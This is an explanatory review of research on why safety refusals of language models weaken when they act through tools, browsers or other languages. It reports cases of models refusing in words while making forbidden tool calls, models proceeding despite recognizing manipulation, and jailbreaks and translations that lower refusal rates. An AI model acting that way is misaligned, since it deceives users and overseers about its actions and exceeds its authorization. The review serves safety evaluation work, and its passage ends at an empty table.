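# Why AI capabilities carry over to new deployment surfaces while safety mitigations often do not

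## Deployment surfaces, safety mitigations and how carry-over is measured

Developers train large language models to decline harmful requests, and they do most of this training and testing in written chat. People also use these models through software tools, on a graphical desktop, by voice, with images, in dozens of languages, and in copies that customers have trained further on their own data. Each of these channels is a deployment surface. A model's capability (what it is able to do, measured by success on tasks) tends to carry over to a new surface. Its safety mitigations, meaning anything a developer has added to stop harmful behaviour, often carry over less well. The transfer gap is the loss of safe behaviour between the surface where a developer trained or tested it and another surface.

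Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Behavior Beyond Text* from a test with mock healthcare tools. They asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. The model wrote that it could not, citing patient privacy, but in the same turn it called the record tool with the option for protected health information switched on. It also asked the user for a patient number, although it had already filled one in.

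In plain chat, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refused a request to pull a student's academic history outside the normal access procedure. But when given a student-record tool and a terse instruction to fetch private details, it called the tool twice and added that no authorization note was required. A model that acts through tools, a browser or a computer is called an agent, and its actions can do harm regardless of what its text says.

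### What a request passes through

A request to a commercial product often first goes through a filter, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Google's *Safety settings* documentation describes one for the Gemini API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Google's models. If the filter blocks a request, the software gets an error code and no content.

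The product then combines the request with a system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever runs the product. It may describe a role, list the available tools or set safety rules. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested a system prompt that told the model to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, process the request and system prompt together. The model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. Developers can reduce risk at this stage by removing hazardous text from the data. OpenAI did this, with a focus on biosecurity, for gpt-oss, the pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. But OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company did most of its effective mitigation after pretraining, because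 filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

Refusal training comes after pretraining and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main method for making models helpful and harmless is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters score highly.

The answer may go through more checks as it is returned. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes those used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Software matches each user query against a list of keywords, and a second model reviews any flagged exchange against eleven written standards and decides whether to retract it. Agents also need checks between the user's input and the final output. Microsoft's *guardrails overview* lists four places where its classifiers can intervene: the user's input, the tool call,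 the material that the tool returns, and the final output.

Data filtering and refusal training are model-level mitigations. Their effect is in the weights, so it carries over wherever the weights are deployed, although whoever holds the weights can train that effect away. Input and output filters, system prompts and access rules are system-level mitigations, which belong to one product and are not included in a copy of the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that some developers would need extra safeguards to replicate the "system-level protections" of OpenAI's own products.

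DeepSeek tested its R1 model with and without the external filter on 1,120 questions about risky subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. The model gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it unmodified gets the higher rate, which is why DeepSeek advises deployers to build a similar filter. The filter also raised flat rejections from 5.6% to 27.3%. By subtraction, answers that were both relevant and suitably cautious fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. On balance, the added rejections mostly replaced unsafe answers, but they also replaced some good ones.

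### Behaviour that fails to take effect, and mitigations nobody attached

Llama 3.1 70B's chat answer shows that it had learned to refuse requests for private student records, but this training did not take effect when the model could respond with a tool call. *AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents, reports the same pattern more broadly. Models refused systematically more often when similar tasks were presented as chat only, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate reaching 95%. The paper suggests that refusal training may have concentrated on chat. Two proposed causes are mismatched generalization (pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does) and shallow alignment (safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, or word fragments, of a response).

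A surface can also be unsafe because nobody put the mitigation there. Microsoft applies its guardrails to the models it sells through Azure, but not to what audio models such as Whisper process. It applies them to agents only if developers build them in its own agent service. Google leaves the Gemini API's adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the models' own safety enough for most uses. Some protections stay on everywhere, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover. But if a company moves a chatbot from an app where someone had switched on the hate-speech filter to one where nobody has, more hateful output may get through even though the model is the same.

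These failures need different repairs, though people often confuse them. An engineer can add a missing filter without retraining the model. OpenAI did this for the voice version of GPT-4o by running its existing text classifier on transcripts of the input and output speech. When a refusal does not take effect, the model needs new training, or the action itself needs a check from outside the model.

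A careless test mixes the effects of training and filters. If a tester compares a chat product with an unfiltered model behind an API, the difference in harmful output includes whatever the product's filters caught. To isolate trained behaviour, the tester needs the same weights on both surfaces, with the same filters or none. DeepSeek's comparison with its rivals has this flaw, as its paper states. DeepSeek could remove the filter from R1, but its figures for other companies' models reflect both the weights and whatever safeguards those companies had placed around them.

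### The matched comparison

A matched comparison puts the same request to the same model on two surfaces. Gupta and colleagues wrote requests in triples, with one version for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools plus a pressuring or manipulative framing. They tested five models, each on 384 harmful triples in finance, healthcare, education and law. They scored the models' actions with 20 rules they wrote, which are short programs that check the name and arguments of a tool call and flag it if, for example, it requests protected data or leaves a required approval blank. Depending on the model, the rules also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, so false alarms add little to the results.

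From the triples they compute conditioned divergence:

**conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat whose tool version is unsafe) / (requests refused in chat)**

In a hypothetical test, a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in chat. The tester then gives it tool versions of those 90 requests, and 27 lead to an unsafe call. Conditioned divergence is 27/90, or 30%. On harmless tasks, the model's success rate falls only from 80% in chat to 76% with tools, so its skill carries over more fully than its refusals.

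The results on harmless tasks make this evidence of a difference between safety and capability. If success on those tasks had also fallen by three-tenths, from 80% to 56%, the sensible conclusion would be that the model handles tools badly in general. Many agent benchmarks cannot distinguish between these situations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes the benchmarks for harmful tasks as predominantly safety-only.

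Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, did include such a control. They gave seven small open-weight models a web-retrieval tool and a fixed web address, and asked either for help with something harmful or for a summary of the page. The models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the summary requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, so an inability to use the tool does not explain the lower rates on harmful requests.

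Conditioned divergence divides by the number of requests refused in chat, so a model that refuses only 10 of 100 requests and then acts unsafely on 3 of those 10 also scores 30%, though it is plainly the more dangerous model. Reports should therefore give the chat refusal rate alongside the score. The measure also counts only changes from refusal to unsafe action, so random variation can inflate it. Models often answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and a model that refused every request with a probability of 90% would appear to lose about a tenth of its refusals if the tester repeated the chat test. Repeating that test is an easy way to measure this baseline. The harmless-task figures in the invented example are net changes, in which gains cancel losses, so a strict counterpart would be the share of tasks solved in chat that the model fails with tools.

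Cartagena and Teixeira use a narrower measure of how often a model refuses in words and attempts a forbidden call in the same run, as Gemma did with the patient record. Separate averages for refusals and forbidden calls don't show how often the two occur together. If a model refuses in half its runs and carries out the harmful action in half, those may be the same runs or entirely different ones.

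### How a comparison can mislead

Three errors can create or hide a gap between surfaces: using different wording on each surface, mistaking incompetence for safety, and mistaking over-refusal for safety.

Wording is hard to keep constant between chat and tool tests, because a request for a tool has to be phrased as one. Gupta and colleagues kept the intent of each triple constant, but only their tool prompts mention tools, so they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of tool-oriented wording. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each scenario once with the tool named and once with only the goal described, and found a significant difference in just one of six models, GPT-5.2, where it was 10 percentage points. Nawal and colleagues found more sensitivity when they changed what the request asked for. Replacing the harmful operation with a neutral phrase, while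 keeping the same web address, shifted the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average. A difference of that size between two loosely matched prompts could be mistaken for an effect of the surface. Converting tests to speech can also affect the results. OpenAI used synthetic speech to turn written tests into spoken ones, and cautioned that an apparent mistake by the model might come from the conversion.

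If a test counts the absence of a harmful action as a success, an incompetent model can look safe. Command R 7B, a small model from the company Cohere, made the fewest unsafe calls in the test by Gupta and colleagues. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so part of its good score reflects its low use of tools in general.

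The obvious correction is to count only the runs in which a model used a tool, but this can also mislead. Under a neutral system prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 21% to 80% across Cartagena and Teixeira's six models, but only from 11% to 24% among runs with at least one tool call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall share, 80%, and called no tool in 74% of its runs. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute its lead mainly to tool avoidance. That may be too harsh, because in most of their scenarios any call to a data tool counts as forbidden, so a model that rightly declines makes no call and the correction excludes its refusals.

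A model can give a harmful answer without calling a tool. Mistral 7B called the retrieval tool on only 8% of the harmful requests used by Nawal and colleagues, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often answered from memory, and 67% of all its responses were harmful, the third-worst result. Better scoring measures what the model accomplished as well as whether it refused. AgentHarm grades each run from 0 to 1 on how far the agent got with the harmful task. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), this helps distinguish a successful attack from one that lowers refusals but leaves the model too impaired to do the task. *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, counts refusals separately from completed tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer of the benchmark's harmful tasks than other models did, and the refusal count suggests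 that unwillingness was one reason, since the model refused more than 57% of the harmful tasks put to it directly.

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A model that declined every request on every surface would have a conditioned divergence of zero but be useless. To detect this, evaluators can put harmless requests through the same test and count the refusals, as *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) does with the harmless versions of AgentHarm's tasks. OpenAI reported both measures for GPT-4o. The model scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in speech on avoiding unsafe output, and 0.81 and 0.82 on avoiding over-refusal, so it had not kept its safety score in speech by refusing more harmless requests.

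## The same harmful request in chat and through tools

In 2024, as companies were starting to connect chat models to browsers and other software, researchers began comparing how models handle the same harmful request in chat and through tools. *AgentHarm*, built by Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, which return made-up results. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the tasks, and its harm score, the average grade for how far it got, was 82.2%. GPT-4o refused about half the tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%.

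Each harmful task has a harmless twin on the same topic, which gives a baseline for competence. The researchers also tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, adapted with only minor changes from earlier work on chat. It cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. With the jailbreak, the agents were nearly as competent on the harmful tasks they did not refuse as on the harmless twins. Claude scored 81.9% on those harmful tasks and 82.0% on the twins, and GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%.

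In a smaller part of the study, the researchers rewrote some of the tasks as chat questions that a model could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these, against 50.0% of the agent tasks, and three Claude models each refused about 7 percentage points more in chat. Every rate is a multiple of 1/44, so each was probably measured on 44 tasks, which would make the gap for each Claude model three tasks. The rewriting also changed the request from an action to a written answer. Under the jailbreak, one model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused less in chat, with a refusal rate of 72.7% against 90.9% on the agent tasks.

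*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that control a web browser. Its test suite, BrowserART, has 100 harmful behaviours on real and synthetic websites. In the paper's best-known result, an agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of them and one built on OpenAI's o1-preview pursued 63. But people had rewritten those prompts to get past the models' refusals, so the figures combine the effects of the browser and the attack. Plain prompts give a more informative comparison. With them, GPT-4o went along with 12% of the behaviours in chat and 74% as a browser agent, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025).

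The difference is very large, but the chat and browser requests were not quite the same. Kumar and colleagues adapted the chat requests to the browser, for example by adding an email address to a request for a manipulative message. They also counted what agents attempted, so the results don't show how much the agents could have completed. The survey cites a similar result from Chiang and colleagues (2025), whose web agent did not refuse 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them on its own. A web agent gives the model extra instructions and page content, and any of these could contribute to the change. Anthropic has since run its own tests on graphical desktops.

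### Refusing and acting in the same run

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The scenarios covered six regulated domains, which were pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. Each domain had seven harmful scenarios, five of which used a jailbreak technique, and two harmless ones. Varying the system prompts and wording, and repeating the tests, produced 17,420 usable runs. Software applied fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was forbidden, so those scores don't depend on another model's judgement.

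All of these runs had tools, so the study has no chat-only run to compare them with, although Gupta and colleagues later described it as having one. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final answer in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude, the share of refusals with an attempted forbidden call was 7%. Under a system prompt that stressed authorization and privacy, that share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

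Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, which comes after all the tool calls, so these figures need some care. A model that fetches a patient's record, sees what it contains and then declines to pass it on would count the same as one that plans to act while claiming to refuse. The first model has still sent a query it should not have, but it has done less damage. Under the safety-focused system prompt, 219 runs combined a refusal with forbidden calls, and 167 of them contained only one such call, which fits either explanation.

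In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal data with placeholders in its written answer but put the real values into its tool calls, which is harder to explain as second thoughts. Claude's unsafe runs followed a different pattern. In its reasoning, it often identified the request as an attempt at manipulation but went ahead anyway, in one case on the grounds that the system's access controls would stop anything improper. A keyword search put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in this category, though nobody measured the search's accuracy.

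Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them, although the test could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 points. But it reduced how often personal data reached the answer, by amounts ranging from 6 points for Claude to 31 points for GLM-4.7. A system-level mitigation can thus limit harm when an agent's trained refusals fail.

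The study included harmless scenarios to check for false alarms, which occurred in 3.8% of those runs overall and in 14.2% of DeepSeek's. These results don't show whether the models finished the harmless work, so the study provides little evidence about capability.

### Adding the chat run

Gupta and colleagues added the missing chat run in October 2026. Their test has 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful. The prompts in each triple share the same intent, domain, style of phrasing and system prompt, so only the tools and the wording that goes with them change. Each domain has five tools, and each tool has one rule to flag unsafe calls. The tools include one that changes a student's grade and one that drafts a medication plan. The models wrote the calls but nothing executed them, so the test covers a single step rather than a longer task.

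The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused in chat and its conditioned divergence, which is the share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call. The two middle columns combine all the system prompts. The last two cover only ordinary tool prompts, one with a neutral system prompt and the other with a system prompt containing explicit safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary tool prompts | Divergence, pressuring tool prompts | Divergence, neutral system prompt | Divergence, safety reminders |
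|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high, which could not have been predicted from their chat results. The margin of error is up to 9 points, so chance could explain the order of Gemma and Command R, but not Qwen's position. Most of the divergence occurred without pressure from the user, which added 14 points for Qwen and 6 for Mistral and did not increase divergence in the other three models.

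Safety reminders reduced divergence in all five models, by 26 points for Llama but only 2 for Mistral. The chat versions had the same reminders, which may have changed which requests the models refused in chat. The last two columns may therefore cover somewhat different sets of requests, and the reminders' effect on any single request could be larger or smaller than the difference between the columns.

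The models called a tool on between 11% and 59% of the harmful requests, and when they did, the result was unsafe 73% to 100% of the time. A model's safety in this test therefore depended almost entirely on whether it called a tool. For harmless requests, Gupta and colleagues recorded how often the models called a tool, but not whether they completed the task. Their results are therefore strong evidence that refusals fail to carry over, but weaker evidence that capability does. They also recorded activity inside the models to look for a cause.

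### Whether the wording explains the gap

A sceptic could object that these experiments change the request as well as the surface. A prompt that names a student-record tool may sound like routine office work, while the chat version sounds like a stranger asking for private data. If so, the model might be responding to the tone of the request, and the tools would matter little.

One way to test this is to keep the prompt fixed and add or remove the tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B this way in a simulated bank. The bank's rules capped transfers at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get under the limit. In one scenario, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer and described it as an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the amount was over the limit,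 but with a transfer tool it made two payments of $1,000.

Across 1,500 runs, Llama never recommended breaking the rules in text. With tools, it made or attempted a prohibited transfer in 63% of the baseline scenarios and in 85% of those with an ambiguous description like the one above. Mistral did sometimes recommend breaking the rules in text, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant there. It did so in 18% of the scenarios that invoked an emergency, the same as its violation rate with tools in those scenarios. In the baseline scenarios, it committed no violations with tools.

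The design deals well with the objection about wording, but it has other weaknesses. A model without tools cannot transfer money, so the study scores what the model writes in one condition and what it does in the other. Some scenarios required arithmetic, and a miscalculation could look like a willingness to break the rules. The study did not report how well the models handled permitted transfers, which would have helped distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations. It also covers a single task, in which the user asks for something a bank forbids, so it tests rule-following more than the refusals that developers train for harmful requests.

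Yu and colleagues also found that Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of the arithmetic scenarios when software blocked them, but completed them in only 41% without blocking. They attribute the difference to enforcement, which is hard to follow because the lower figure comes from the condition without it. It seems more likely that some calls failed or that Llama behaved differently in the two conditions.

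A much larger study, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), kept the user's request identical and tested 11 recent multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. It used nearly 8,000 pairs of images and harmful questions from three public benchmarks. For example, a photograph of a pickpocket was paired with a question about how to do the same. The tools could zoom in on the image, label its contents, read any text in it or run code on it. These tools are harmless, so any harm would be in the final written answer. The experiment therefore measures whether working through tools weakens a model's written refusals.

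Every model failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests through tools than in chat, on every benchmark. The average increase was 5.7 points, and increases by model ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. The paper's headline figure, a relative increase of up to 68.7%, is GLM-5V-Turbo's rise from 24.9% to 42.0% on one benchmark. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100.

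These are net changes, but Takehi and colleagues also counted the changes in each direction. On the largest benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 with tools did not refuse 228 requests that it had refused without them, and it refused 96 that it had not refused before. The 228 are between 6% and 7% of the requests it had refused without tools, but the 96 changes in the other direction suggest that a good part of the 228 is ordinary variation between runs.

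The system prompts did differ, since one told the model to use tools. To measure the effect of this difference, Takehi and colleagues tested each condition on the five proprietary models with both a long, structured system prompt and a very short one. Tools increased failures by 3.8 points with the short prompt and 4.2 points with the long one, while the prompt's structure made a difference of at most half a point. The long instructions are therefore not the main cause, but the test does not fully separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording, because even the short version told the model to use tools to answer.

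In another check, Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original image. Failures stayed at about 34%, so the effect does not seem to come from what the zoom tool returns. Failures also rose with the number of tool calls, and the researchers suggest that the harmful request gets lost as tool output accumulates. This correlation is weak evidence, since a model that is already going to refuse has little need to call a tool. Showing the model the original image and question again before its final answer is a better test, and it reduced failures by 7.6%. But this step also discarded the model's first answer and switched off its tools, either of which might have reduced failures.

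AgentHarm also tests the effect of forcing a model to respond with a tool call, which some providers let software do, while keeping the user's wording the same. Forcing a tool call reduced Claude 3 Haiku's refusals from 83.7% to 63.3% and raised its harm score from 11.1% to 33.9%. Claude 3 Opus still refused about 85% of the tasks, but its harm score rose from 14.4% to 29.5%, presumably because it carried out some steps before refusing.

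Wording can still matter a lot in some cases. Cartagena and Teixeira found that naming the tool increased GPT-5.2's forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in pharmaceuticals, finance and infrastructure, but reduced them by 19 points in employment. These effects partly cancel in the model's overall average. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that wording explains the whole gap, but it is still unknown how much of the 10% to 52% reported by Gupta and colleagues comes from wording.

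### Planning, long tasks and late refusals

An agent has to plan which tools to use and in what order, as well as call them. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this planning affects refusals. It used 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks in a simulated environment with 53 general-purpose tools. In one condition, the agent chose its own tools. In the other, it received the correct tool for each step and only had to fill in the details.

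All eight models refused harmful tasks more often when they were given the correct tools than when they had to choose their own. The refusal rate rose from 27% to 70% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, from 39% to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 78% to 91% for GPT-5, and from 57% to 63% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Ma and colleagues conclude that planning crowds out safety. Alternatively, the list of correct tools may reveal the plan, and a model that can see all the steps of a fraud has more reason to refuse. Some models also became more cautious in general. GPT-5-Mini refused 10% of the harmless tasks when it chose its own tools and 35% when it did not. General caution cannot explain the result for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which went from refusing 74% of harmful tasks to refusing 94% but refused no harmless ones in either condition.

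The study has no chat condition, so it cannot directly measure the gap between chat and tools. But when Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether each harmful task might cause harm, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time. Most of the missing refusals are therefore unlikely to come from a failure to recognize the danger, although asking directly about harm also gives the models a strong hint.

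Ma and colleagues varied the length of the tasks and how well each one concealed its purpose. Concealment reduced refusals fairly consistently. Length had no consistent effect, and several models appeared safer on the longest tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the agents' failure to plan the tasks, which the test counted as refusal. If so, some of the apparent safety would disappear as the models got better at planning.

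The timing of refusals also varied. About three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, and on average it carried out 14% of the harmful steps in a task. Qwen3-32B rarely stopped once it had started and carried out 79%. A test that ends with the first tool call, like the one by Gupta and colleagues, does not count late refusals. The value of a late refusal depends on the task. For example, stopping after the first payment is less useful than stopping before it.

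### How much the gap varies

The gap between refusals in chat and through tools differs across models, so acting through tools does not inevitably weaken refusals by a certain amount. Model size does not predict the gap either. In Gupta and colleagues' results, the gap for the 70-billion-parameter Llama falls between those for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and the 7-billion-parameter Command R.

Comparing successive versions of the same model is more informative. Takehi and colleagues tested three pairs, and the table shows the average share of harmful requests that each version failed to refuse.

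| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4% | 42.1% | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% | 10.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% | 4.7 |

Kimi K2.6 was nearly 9 points better than its predecessor without tools but only about 1 point better with them. A developer that tested it only without tools would have greatly overestimated its progress. Gemini's improvement carried over fully to tool use. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor on these benchmarks, by about the same amount with and without tools. The study did not examine what the developers had changed, so its results don't show why Gemini's improvement carried over and most of Kimi's did not.

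The gap can also grow when a product runs a model in a different mode. Google offers Gemini 3 Flash in an agentic vision mode with its own built-in tools. Takehi and colleagues found that the model failed to refuse 33.1% of harmful requests in its ordinary mode and 48.2% in agentic vision mode. The increase was larger than in any of their main experiments, but they could not control the tools or see which part of the system caused it.

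System prompts can change an agent's behaviour even more. The safety-focused prompt used by Cartagena and Teixeira raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. A prompt encouraging tool use lowered GPT-5.2's share to 16%. DeepSeek's share rose from 21% to 50% under the same prompt, mainly because it made fewer calls of every kind. Results also varied by subject. Under the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 98% of employment runs but only 49% of infrastructure runs.

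In AgentHarm, a two-sentence instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%. The same instruction raised Mistral Large 2's rate from 1.1% to only 32.7%, and the rate fell to zero when the researchers added the jailbreak. Adding such an instruction to the system prompt is easy, but how much it helps depends on the model. Researchers have also reduced harmful tool calls by training models on refusals in text.

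## The same harmful request in different languages

Translating a harmful request changes its words but not its purpose, and it gives the model no new powers. A good translation is therefore a cleaner test of whether refusals carry over than the switch from chat to tools. Researchers began running this test in 2023, mostly by translating English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. Their results for GPT-4 fit the idea that skills carry over to new surfaces while refusals do not, but results for newer models fit it much less well.

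### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and sorted them by hand into those that engaged with the request, those that refused it and those that were unclear. Unclear answers were nonsense or contained neither harmful information nor a refusal. The table shows the results for English and seven of the other languages.

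| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The study's best-known figure is 79%, which later papers, such as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), often compare with the 1% for English. But in the 79% figure, a request counts as successful if GPT-4 engaged with it in any of the four low-resource languages, so each request got four attempts, compared with one in English. The same count for four high-resource languages is 11%, which is a fairer comparison and still leaves a very large gap.

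Unclear answers also matter, because a test that reported only harmful answers would rank Hmong as safer than Scots Gaelic, although GPT-4 hardly ever refused in Hmong. Among the clear answers, it engaged with 86% of the requests in Hmong and 49% in Scots Gaelic. Some unclear answers came from misunderstandings, such as reading a request for a computer script as one for a play script. The share of clear answers fell from 100% in English to 70% in Zulu, while refusals fell from 99% to 17%. GPT-4 therefore kept much more of its ability to give a relevant answer than of its tendency to refuse, though giving a relevant answer takes little skill.

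For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. They grouped the languages by their share of the text in a large web crawl and counted those below 0.1% as low-resource. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% in the high-resource group (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese) and 10.2% in the low-resource group (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The corresponding rates for the older ChatGPT model were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%.

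These rates are much lower than those for Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The difference probably comes from the languages themselves, because both studies tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali and got almost the same result, 13.3% and 12.7%, despite using different requests and translators. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource, so averages for "low-resource languages" from different studies may not cover the same languages.

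Deng and colleagues also put a popular English jailbreak in front of each request. GPT-4's unsafe rate rose to 28% for English requests and to an average of 41% for the other nine languages. With the jailbreak, the rate depended much less on how much training text a language had.

### How researchers build these tests

A translated test keeps the intent of each request constant only if the translation is accurate. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to check Deng's requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the checkers found notable or serious problems in 11% of the translations. One request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car. Errors this serious were unusually common among the requests on which models looked much less safe than expected, presumably because a helpful answer to a harmless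 question can look like compliance with the original request. Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the request-by-request variation in the gap between expected and observed safety.

A correctly translated prompt can still be a poor test if it relies on another country's laws. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes in ten languages. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test for copyright violations, but the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so the request no longer tested for them in that setting.

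Requests that native speakers write from scratch avoid this problem, but they are harder to match with English ones. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The model refused about 90% of the paired English requests, 55% of those in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna defines a score for the share of English refusals that a language loses:

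**score = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)**

By this formula, the losses range from 0.39 for Yoruba to 0.61 for Igala. The published scores, 0.35 to 0.55, are simple differences between the refusal rates.

The design probably exaggerates the gap. The English requests are blunt, while the others present the same harmful purpose as folklore, history or drama, so the framing changes along with the language. Faruna's software also detects refusals mainly from English phrases such as "I can't", so it can count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna documents four cases in which Gemini gave harmful help in a West African language but not in English. These cases show that the failure occurs, but the refusal rates are too uncertain to show how often.

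Researchers also have to choose whether to judge answers in the original language or in translation. Deng and colleagues translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 judge them. This lets one judge rate every language, but the translation can garble a clear answer or tidy up a muddled one. A judge that reads the original avoids those errors but needs to understand the language well. In the institutes' exercise, a model judged the answers and people checked its verdicts. The people disagreed with the model on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, most often because it had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be less direct, which makes them easier to miss.

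Incoherent answers are a problem under either method. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that models gave more harmful answers and more irrelevant ones in low-resource languages. In the institutes' exercise, a question in Telugu about whether a named man was someone's biological parent got a rambling answer about film stars, partly in English. It revealed nothing private, but only because it made no sense. Vij and colleagues added a separate label for such cases. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers instead of having it write freely.

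### What newer models do

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that a safety gap between languages persists. They also found that African languages have few safety benchmarks and that translated tests miss harms rooted in local culture. But the review's main figures for translated requests are those from 2023, and it leaves out two large studies from May 2026 that tested much newer models.

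One of these, *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), repeated Deng's test on 13 models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, which here included English. The table shows the difference for each model. A positive number means the model was less safe in low-resource languages.

| Model | Difference, in points |
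|---|---|
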